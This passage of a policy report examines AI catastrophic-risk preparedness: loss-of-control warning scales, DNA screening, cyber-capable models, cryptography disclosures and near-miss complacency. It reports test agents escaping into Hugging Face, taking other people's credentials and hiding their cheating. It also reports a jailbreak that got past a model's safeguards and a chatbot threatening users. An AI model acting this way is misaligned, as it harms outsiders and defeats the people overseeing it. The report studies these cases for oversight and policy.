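Most outside bodies acted only after the danger had passed. METR and Redwood became involved after the agents had stopped, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests in late August, and California issued its subpoena ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Hugging Face was the exception, because it detected the attack and replaced some of the stolen credentials itself. Developers therefore gained practice in containing agents that summer. Governments gained practice in investigating companies but almost none in helping with containment.

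### Plans and exercises

Five months earlier, the Institute for Security and Technology had proposed a way to prepare. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts agree on which signs would suggest that a threat is growing, decide what to do at each level of warning, and then watch for the signs.

The proposed warning levels depend on where seven signs appear and how serious they are. Four of the signs are deception, manipulation of people, attempts by a system to preserve itself, and unauthorised acquisition of resources such as passwords or computing power. The other three are scheming, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Scheming means secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing an aim that worked in training but causes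 harm in a new situation. Drift is a gradual loss of good behaviour as a system remains in use.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
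| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is large and hard to contain |

The Hugging Face break-in is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents acquired other people's credentials, tried to conceal their cheating, carried a habit from training into a new setting where it was harmful, and damaged an outside company, which together look more like level 4. The scale is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders once people start using it for real work, but the July agents reached outsiders before that point. Anyone adopting the scale would need to change it so that an escape from a test is rated by its consequences. Otherwise, officials could spend the first day of an emergency arguing about the level.

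Agreed levels would still have helped. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether a network scan by agents was serious enough to stop a test. With a list of warning signs and an agreed response to each, they would have had a reason to stop it and less need to worry about interrupting colleagues' work. OpenAI is now writing such triggers for its staff. Governments would need their own, including an agreement on which signs a developer should report to them and whom to call.

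Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe two tabletop exercises run by the institute, in which participants talked through imaginary emergencies that included elements of a loss-of-control incident. The exercises revealed a gap in people's understanding of what losing control of an AI system could lead to. In September 2025, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate proposed that the Department of Energy evaluate the risk.

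Governments have also rehearsed some related emergencies. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks, ran a tabletop exercise with AI companies about a security incident involving an AI system. It ran another that September, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. This groundwork is useful because a company in Hugging Face's position needs to know whom to tell. But the guide mainly covers attacks that target or use AI. In a loss of control, responders would also have to deal with a developer that might not know its own model was responsible.

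The events of July would make a good exercise for officials. Participants could start with what Hugging Face knew on 16 July, that someone had broken in, and try to work out whose agents had done it. The organisers could then add a copy of the model running on rented computers in another country. Officials would have to establish who could order the owner to switch it off, what evidence they would need and how to get it from the developer. They should hold the exercise at a weekend, because the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday and the alert that finally led OpenAI to them came on a Sunday.

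## Protection against AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks

Stopping someone from using AI to build a weapon or break into computers depends on who can use the model, what it will answer, and what the user can buy or attack afterwards. Governments and companies have built several protections and made some of them much stricter in 2026, so critics of iterative deployment overstate their case when they say that institutions busy with cheating and fraud have left this danger largely unaddressed. But hardly any of these protections began as a response to everyday AI harms.

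| Protection | What it grew out of |
|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Biosecurity work since 2002 |
| Refusals and filters for dangerous biology questions | Developers' plans for catastrophic misuse, using methods from content moderation |
| Early access for defenders to models that are good at hacking | The cybersecurity custom of telling a product's maker about a flaw before the public |
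| The American order of June 2026 restricting two models | Export controls on sensitive technology |
| Post-quantum encryption | Preparation for quantum computers |
| Monitoring of accounts for misuse | Everyday spam, fraud and abuse |

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which make it from a sequence the customer sends. Some laboratories make it themselves with benchtop machines. To screen an order, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. A hospital laboratory developing a diagnostic test can usually show such a reason. If a customer cannot, the supplier can refuse the order and tell the police.

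Gene synthesis screening is much older than ChatGPT. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private organisations began working on ways to prevent misuse, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. By the mid-2000s they had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* dates the first comprehensive federal guidance, issued by the American health department, to 2010.

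Worry about AI helped turn the guidance into a requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening framework, and the resulting 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. As in the EU, a broad measure on AI led to a rule against catastrophic misuse. President Trump rescinded the order, but in May 2025 he signed another, on the safety of biological research, that called for a stricter screening framework with penalties.

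The White House published the result on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it will work once it takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST, the standards agency, check their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

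Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. NIST will now test them by trying to get dangerous orders past their screening. The software will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, without waiting for harm to occur. California's AI safety law mostly lacks this kind of pre-harm trigger. A DNA supplier will have to report a suspicious order, but an AI developer whose model advised the same customer may have no such duty.

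The policy's main weakness is that it applies only to people who take federal research money, so private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can charge less than those that do. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports several experts' reactions. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy as a start and hoped it would push suppliers to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use, or ways of altering a pathogen without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for everything it has to do in a short time.

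Congress could extend screening to all buyers. Large American suppliers support such a law, and in June scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for one in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Senate has a bill, S. 3741, and the House has another, H.R. 10197, but neither has become law. House members introduced theirs on 31 August and sent it to a committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

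Britain has relied on official but voluntary guidance for suppliers, published in 2024. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government was planning tighter controls on gene-making technology because AI might help terrorists misuse it. The European Commission proposed EU-wide screening duties in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, but they cannot bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the Council agree on them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without waiting for a treaty, so that they can keep selling to American customers.

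Sentinel Bio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, has proposed targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). The targets include more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if suppliers met the first target, up to a fifth of them might not be screening properly.

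### Developers' safeguards on biology

AI developers try to stop a dangerous project earlier, when someone asks a model for help. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote policies specifying which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic first applied its stricter level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July. These policies are a clear example of planning for catastrophe, because the companies wrote them before most of the lawsuits over chatbots and acted on them before anyone had shown that a model had helped cause an epidemic.

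The safeguards themselves draw more on ordinary content moderation. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers read the conversation and block an answer if it looks harmful, much as older filters block spam or abusive posts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its hacking classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who finds a small gap in the filter is still far from getting anything dangerous. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has extra restrictions on biology as well as hacking, according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

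Refusing some harmless questions in order to block dangerous ones is easier to justify for pathogens than for most subjects, but vaccine researchers ask many of the questions that an attacker might ask. To give these researchers full answers, a developer has to check who its customers are, as DNA suppliers do. There is also little public evidence on how well these safeguards work against a determined person, because failures are rare and kept secret, and a developer can't safely publish a dangerous answer to show that its filter missed it.

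One biological safeguard seems to have come from work on deepfakes. Google DeepMind developed its SynthID watermark to identify AI-generated images and later used it for text. The company's biosecurity and provenance teams have made a trial version that marks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA supplier could use the mark to learn more about where an order came from. But as with images, an attacker could choose a tool that doesn't add a mark.

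If prevention fails, health services have to detect and contain the outbreak. The critics have a stronger case here. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some classes of threat. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparation, which help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate. In July 2026, Britain added a disease-monitoring plan to its 2023 biosecurity strategy (Cabinet Office, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, 2026). In October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million from public funds and companies (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026), but the lab is too new to have shown results.

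### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws in software and writing code that uses them to break in. It said this skill came from the model's general ability to understand and change complex software, rather than from an effort to build a hacking tool.

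Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations that could use it for defence. The first group had about 50 members, including large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and warned that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

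By long-standing practice in cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Glasswing applies the same practice to a model that can find thousands of flaws.

Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each of the two skills. It combined about 15 tests, most of them on exploiting flaws, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

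The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Together, 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. But they were suddenly spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it wasted less of people's time, by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

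The British government's AI Security Institute also reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, Quinn reported on the news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

How long the defenders' head start lasted depends on which comparison is right. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by mid-May, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at both skills. Epoch AI argued that some testers who saw no gap between Mythos and the ordinary GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos, and that the version given to Glasswing members was much stronger. Either way, the head start was a matter of months. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone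 repairs it and they install the repair, which takes many hospitals and small firms longer than the head start lasted.

### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing members with fewer. Three days later the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the country as well as abroad, including, Anthropic noted, its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

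The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for releasing its models' weights.

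The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

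Most public information about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. If its tests are right, though, the order did little to limit foreign attackers, who lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days but could have done the same work with Kimi. The defenders in Glasswing lost their best tool at the same time.

The order might have done less damage if Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality. Unlike banks, AI companies have mostly asked users only for an email address and a means of payment. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need a way to check nationality. Such checks would allow a narrower response to a future order, but users would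 lose some privacy.

Officials and the company also had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Security specialists have scored software flaws on a common scale for about twenty years. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are now drafting a similar scale for jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. A government with its own experts and an agreed scale could have checked that claim before acting, or within a day or two of a temporary order.

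### The weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced a much more serious finding on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Encryption keeps a bank login secret because reading it without the key would require solving a mathematical problem too hard for any computer. The same kind of mathematics lets a computer check that a software update came from its maker. If someone finds a shortcut through the problem, they may be able to read private messages or forge approvals for software updates, and repairing one company's software will not help. The companies said that the weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. They did not name the affected algorithms or explain their methods, and they said there was no immediate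 threat to the public.

They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, three days before the companies explained their part, the government urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

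Post-quantum cryptography was already available because mathematicians had been worrying about quantum computers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most widely used methods of exchanging keys and signing messages. Nobody was close to building one, but NIST began looking for replacements in 2016. Researchers around the world proposed candidates and spent years trying to break one another's, and NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. According to the joint statement, the new standards rely on different mathematics and do not have the weaknesses that the AI models found.

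This is probably the best recent example of preparation for one danger helping with another. It worked because replacing the old methods protects an organisation whether a quantum computer breaks them or an AI model finds a shortcut. But the case offers little support for the idea that societies prepare by coping with everyday harms, because NIST had no small quantum attacks to learn from. It started from a mathematical proof that a serious danger was possible.

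NIST also prepared for the possibility that its new standards would fail. Two of the first three depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third uses different mathematics and is a backup for one of them, and in 2025 NIST chose a backup for the other. That precaution looks wiser now. Anthropic has recently published research on lattice cryptography too, although the joint statement says it is unrelated to the new weaknesses.

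Published standards don't protect systems until organisations adopt them. More than two years after NIST published the standards, Anthropic and OpenAI still expected to need several more years to finish switching. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer, and the eight companies set no common deadline. Switching also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. A hostile government that has stored old encrypted traffic may be able to read it if it finds one of these weaknesses.

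Secrecy delays attackers, but nobody knows for how long. Two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too. The joint statement acknowledges that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. Outsiders cannot check how serious the findings are without details that would also help attackers.

The December disclosure went more smoothly than the June dispute. After that dispute, Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about serious findings and to assign staff to work with them. In December both companies reported the problem themselves, and officials had advice ready before the news came out. OpenAI was not part of the June dispute, so the improvement may have had other causes. But officials and Anthropic had learned whom to contact from the June dispute, which was over a fairly minor jailbreak. Defenders of iterative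 deployment expect this kind of carry-over.

### Skills from ordinary misuse, and models anyone can download

Account monitoring has benefited more than any other protection from experience with everyday misuse. A team that looks for fraudsters learns to connect accounts that belong to the same person, to notice when someone keeps rephrasing a refused request, and to close accounts without warning the owner. The same skills help to find people trying to get weapons advice. Anthropic keeps customers' data on Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and accepts that it has lost some goodwill by doing so. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Fraud investigators would still need a biologist to tell them which conversations matter.

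Protections against catastrophic risks can resemble protections against present-day AI harms without having developed from them. DNA suppliers check their customers much as banks do, but they started long before AI voice cloning, so they did not learn the practice from AI fraud. AI companies, however, could learn from both industries.

None of these skills helps once people can download a model's weights. The developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, close their accounts or add a better classifier, and users can retrain the model to stop it refusing. Nearly all the protection then has to come from measures that work regardless of which model an attacker uses, such as DNA screening, patched software and post-quantum encryption.

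Banning downloadable models would also hamper defenders. Hugging Face turned to one in July, when the leading commercial models refused to help it investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing their weights.

It may be more realistic to treat the lag between closed and open models as a deadline for repairing software. The British institute found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. On that estimate, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, or somewhat later, since Mythos was unusually far ahead. Software makers therefore had only months to repair the flaws that Mythos found.

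Nobody has published a comparable estimate for biology, where the deadline may be longer or shorter. The new American screening policy will take about eleven months to take full effect, and it will not cover buyers without federal funding until Congress acts. NTI hopes the Congress that begins in January 2027 will pass a law early in its term, with officials taking another year to write the rules.

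## Whether manageable harms breed complacency

An institution that has handled hundreds of AI harms without a disaster could end up less prepared for a catastrophe than one that has handled none. People may treat the lack of a disaster as proof that they were safe, or get used to conditions that would once have alarmed them. Everyday cases may also use up the attention, staff and money needed for rarer dangers. These problems have different remedies. Explaining a near miss better may correct a false sense of safety, but an overworked agency would still need more staff.

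### False comfort after a near miss

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who also worked on the study of airline near misses, tested how people judge a manager who avoids failure by chance. In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students, NASA staff and NASA contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure, depending on the version. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the successful one. An organisation that judges its managers this way may promote people for being lucky.

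In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt the danger was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If officials react to AI in the same way, surveys of how probable they think a catastrophe is could miss the change, because an official might give the same figure every year while feeling less and less need to act on it.

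The effect also appeared in decisions about storms. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, first asked people whether they would buy flood insurance, and those who had information about a past near miss were less likely to buy it. A second study asked about evacuating from a hurricane and varied the stated probability of damage, and the near miss still had a strong effect. According to a press release on Newswise, even specialists in risk and natural disasters chose less insurance after a near miss, and some participants chose none.

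But a near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deepwater oil drilling. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, they underestimated the next danger and took more risk. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, they were more willing to protect themselves. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, call the first kind "resilient" near misses, because people conclude that the system can withstand the hazard, and the second kind "vulnerable" near misses.

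Near misses seem more likely to breed complacency when they cause no visible harm. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared three groups of people, who read about a harmless near miss, one with obvious bad consequences, or neither. Those who read about the harmless one were the least likely to protect themselves from a hurricane. Reading about it had also made them more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices.

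Some comfort after surviving is rational. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that each serious AI incident has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10 chance of turning into a disaster, and five incidents then pass without one. The probability of that is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, if the risk is low and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if it is high. The probability that the risk is high therefore falls from 50 per cent to

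0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.95) ≈ 38 per cent

So the official should be slightly reassured. But the calculation assumes that the sixth incident will be like the first five, which is doubtful when developers release more capable models every few months. Coping with most everyday harms should reassure the official even less. A school that has coped with chatbot-written essays has not narrowly escaped an engineered epidemic, because cheating could never have led to one.

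### What happened after real storms

These experiments mostly used imaginary situations. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, studied a real near miss. They surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida between 29 August and 2 September 2019, while forecasters thought Dorian might hit the state. The hurricane turned away, and a few months later they surveyed 255 of the same people again. Respondents' average score for worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but their concern about the consequences and their estimates of a flood's probability and damage did not change significantly.

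This is weak evidence for false comfort because people naturally worry more when a hurricane is approaching, and the researchers had no survey from before the threat to show whether Dorian had left people less worried than usual. *Close encounters* also describes an older study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation only slightly influenced their decisions.

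*A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* bears more directly on whether adaptation itself causes complacency. It surveyed 2,774 people in Florida and Texas repeatedly over five years. As they prepared for storms, they saw less risk to themselves, which was partly justified. But few bought flood insurance or made their homes more resistant to storms. More of them took measures such as assembling an emergency kit, which offer less protection against future storms. The study suggests that adapting may lower people's sense of danger and leave them less prepared for later threats.

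A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might introduce AI literacy lessons, deepfake labels and a complaints website, and feel much better prepared, although none of these would help contain an escaped model. The measures would still be worth having, and would do harm only if ministers treated them as a substitute for more expensive protection.

The storm studies concern individuals, while institutions have procedures, investigators and staff whose job is to watch for risks. Airlines learn from near misses when the danger is obvious. Tinsley also thinks organisations can learn from near misses and prevent disasters, but often don't, sometimes because of poor leadership or ordinary psychology.

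One easy remedy would be for incident-reporting rules to require developers to say which parts of a good outcome depended on luck. When a developer reports that it has stopped a misbehaving agent, it can say that its safeguards worked, or it can explain what would have happened if the agent had behaved slightly differently. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a report could truthfully emphasise either that OpenAI shut the agents down or that it needed nine days to find every running version. The experiments suggest that readers of the second account would be more likely to demand better protection.

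### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

A single lucky escape can give an organisation false comfort. An organisation can also come to accept a risk gradually, as its idea of what is normal changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle accident that killed all seven crew members.

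The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments. Engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would not damage the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them. Their tests indicated that a ring would still seal the joint with considerably more damage, and each joint had a second ring in case the first failed. The engineers classed the problem as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle kept flying.

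Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, decided the risk was acceptable, and approved another launch. Each decision relied on the one before. Engineers came to expect damage that had surprised them in 1981, and when it got worse they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. By 1985 most flights were returning with some damage to the seals.

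The evening before Challenger's last launch, forecasters predicted unusually cold weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the rubber seals would work poorly in the cold and advised against launching. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice. After years in which the seals had been judged safe enough, the engineers effectively had to prove that they were unsafe.

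Many people had accused managers of knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan agreed that the schedule mattered, but thought the people involved had mostly followed the rules and believed they were acting safely. That makes the case more worrying, because an organisation can't prevent this kind of failure just by hiring honest people and telling them to follow procedures.

An extract on disaster planning in Literary Hub treats Vaughan's account as an example of people misreading near misses. The two ideas overlap, but besides taking comfort from luck, NASA's engineers ran tests and wrote reports, and the reports helped make the damage look normal. An AI company could similarly investigate every incident, fix each fault it found, and still become steadily more tolerant of agents that break rules.

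OpenAI showed signs of complacency in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff dealt with individual warnings and let testing continue. The company became much stricter after the break-in, whereas NASA's tolerance lasted for years. It is too early to know whether OpenAI's stricter habits will last. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, but it later came to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted the joint problems, until a foam strike destroyed Columbia.

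It can be hard to tell complacency from learning. A regulator that reacts less strongly to the hundredth deepfake than to the first may have become complacent, or it may have learned that deepfakes are less dangerous than it feared. The same difficulty will arise under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the class of models facing the strictest rules may change as society adapts, so officials will have to judge whether society has become better at handling those models or has merely got used to them.

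Institutions can make that judgement easier by writing down in advance what would make them act. Suppose a developer decides in January that it will stop a test if an agent reaches the internet without permission. If it wants to relax that rule in June, someone should have to explain what new evidence shows that an escape is less dangerous. Six earlier escapes that did no harm would not be enough. The developer should also compare each incident with the original rule, not only with the previous incident. Doing this would have helped NASA.

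### Whether gradual change prevents a strong reaction

In a November 2025 statement, OpenAI said that people had talked about the Turing test for decades, but that not much about the world changed when AI passed it. The test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is whether a machine can converse so well that people cannot tell it from a human. OpenAI expected rapid progress to continue and daily life to "still feel surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia.

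Defenders of gradual release can take this as a sign that society can absorb even remarkable changes. But people who see little change in their own lives may fail to notice how much the dangers have grown. OpenAI called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense".

In 2026, some campaigners for a halt to frontier AI development developed this worry into a framework for when a smaller AI disaster would serve as a warning shot, meaning an event that leads governments to act effectively before a much larger one. They argued that the event must be plausible, come early enough, and make a strong impression. It should also be sudden, because people adjust to slow changes, and surprising, because an event that everyone expected gives nobody a reason to rethink. People must connect it with AI and want to restrain AI as a result, and someone must have a workable policy ready.

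Iterative deployment makes sudden surprises less likely, since it aims to spread change out and let people see what is coming. Cyberattacks show how this could breed complacency. In 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company stopped the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically more sophisticated, but it lasted only a few hours and got little attention outside the security field. If AI-assisted attacks become slightly worse each month, there may never be one as memorable as the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

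Armed robots may be another case. Ukraine has carried out attacks with robots alone, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to machines. A few years ago that would have sounded like science fiction, but people have mostly treated it as defence industry news. Governments and companies may also respond to a frightening use of AI by buying more AI. An army that sees robots reduce its casualties will want robots, and a company that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack will want AI to defend itself.

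An epidemic would be sudden and frightening enough to shock institutions, but investigators might never establish that AI helped cause it, particularly if the attacker spread the work across several accounts and models. The shock may also not be enough to make institutions act, since governments have done surprisingly little after COVID-19 to prevent another pandemic.

The argument is plausible but untested. The campaigners graded a few possible events by their own judgement, and they already believed that nobody should wait for a warning shot. Their framework also omits the risk that governments may act fast and badly after a sudden shock. The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models may have been an example. Gradual change gives officials more time to understand the problem, even if it makes them less eager to act.

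People also have to recognise warnings. A small failure often looks harmless or even funny because the system is too weak to do damage. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, many found it amusing because it could not carry out its threats. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and users moved on. A similar threat from a capable agent would be much more serious, but by then people may be used to hearing such threats.

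### Public concern has not faded

Americans have become more concerned about AI as its use has spread, whereas concern should have fallen if everyday contact made people complacent. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025. American students' worries about AI also grew during 2025, as they used it more for homework.

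These figures are good evidence against general habituation but weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because someone who worries about jobs or homework may never have thought about loss of control. The Pew figures also stopped rising after 2023, although AI became much more capable over the next two years. Concern that stays level while the danger grows could still be a mild form of habituation.

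Politicians have become more willing to propose drastic measures. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine *Reason*. The bill has not become law, and a bill needs only a few sponsors, so it is evidence that the subject has entered mainstream politics, but not that most legislators want a ban.

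David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that governments can act without first suffering a disaster. In his experience, concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people either have not paid attention to the danger or do not understand it, rather than being indifferent to it. Job losses, public statements by experts and relatively harmless incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could change that.

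Krueger also thinks people who expect governments to wait for a disaster are making the wrong comparison. Politicians could often wait for a plane crash or a chemical spill before passing a law, because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI failure could kill everyone, including them. Krueger expects that if they understood this, they would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before anyone had exploded one.

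The American government did grasp the danger of nuclear weapons early, but it responded by building the bomb first. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on how to achieve it and built thousands of weapons. A government that suddenly understood how powerful AI could become might likewise decide to race. Krueger makes a good case that people can come to fear a technology without a catastrophe, but a weaker case that this fear leads to restraint.

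Research on terrorism supports the idea that small incidents can keep people alert. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* found that the sense of danger fades after an attempted attack, but that further attempts revive it. Concern about terrorism in general fades more slowly than concern about a particular kind of attack. If AI is similar, regular incidents may keep people worried about AI as a whole even as they worry less about deepfakes or cheating.

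Repetition has the opposite effect in some studies. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that residents who had escaped serious damage tended to assume the aftershocks would not hurt them either. An attempted terrorist attack may keep people alert because someone clearly meant to kill, whereas a house that comes through an earthquake undamaged seems strong. An AI incident could have either effect, depending on whether people remember that an agent tried to escape or that the developer caught it.

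### Whether everyday harms take resources from larger ones

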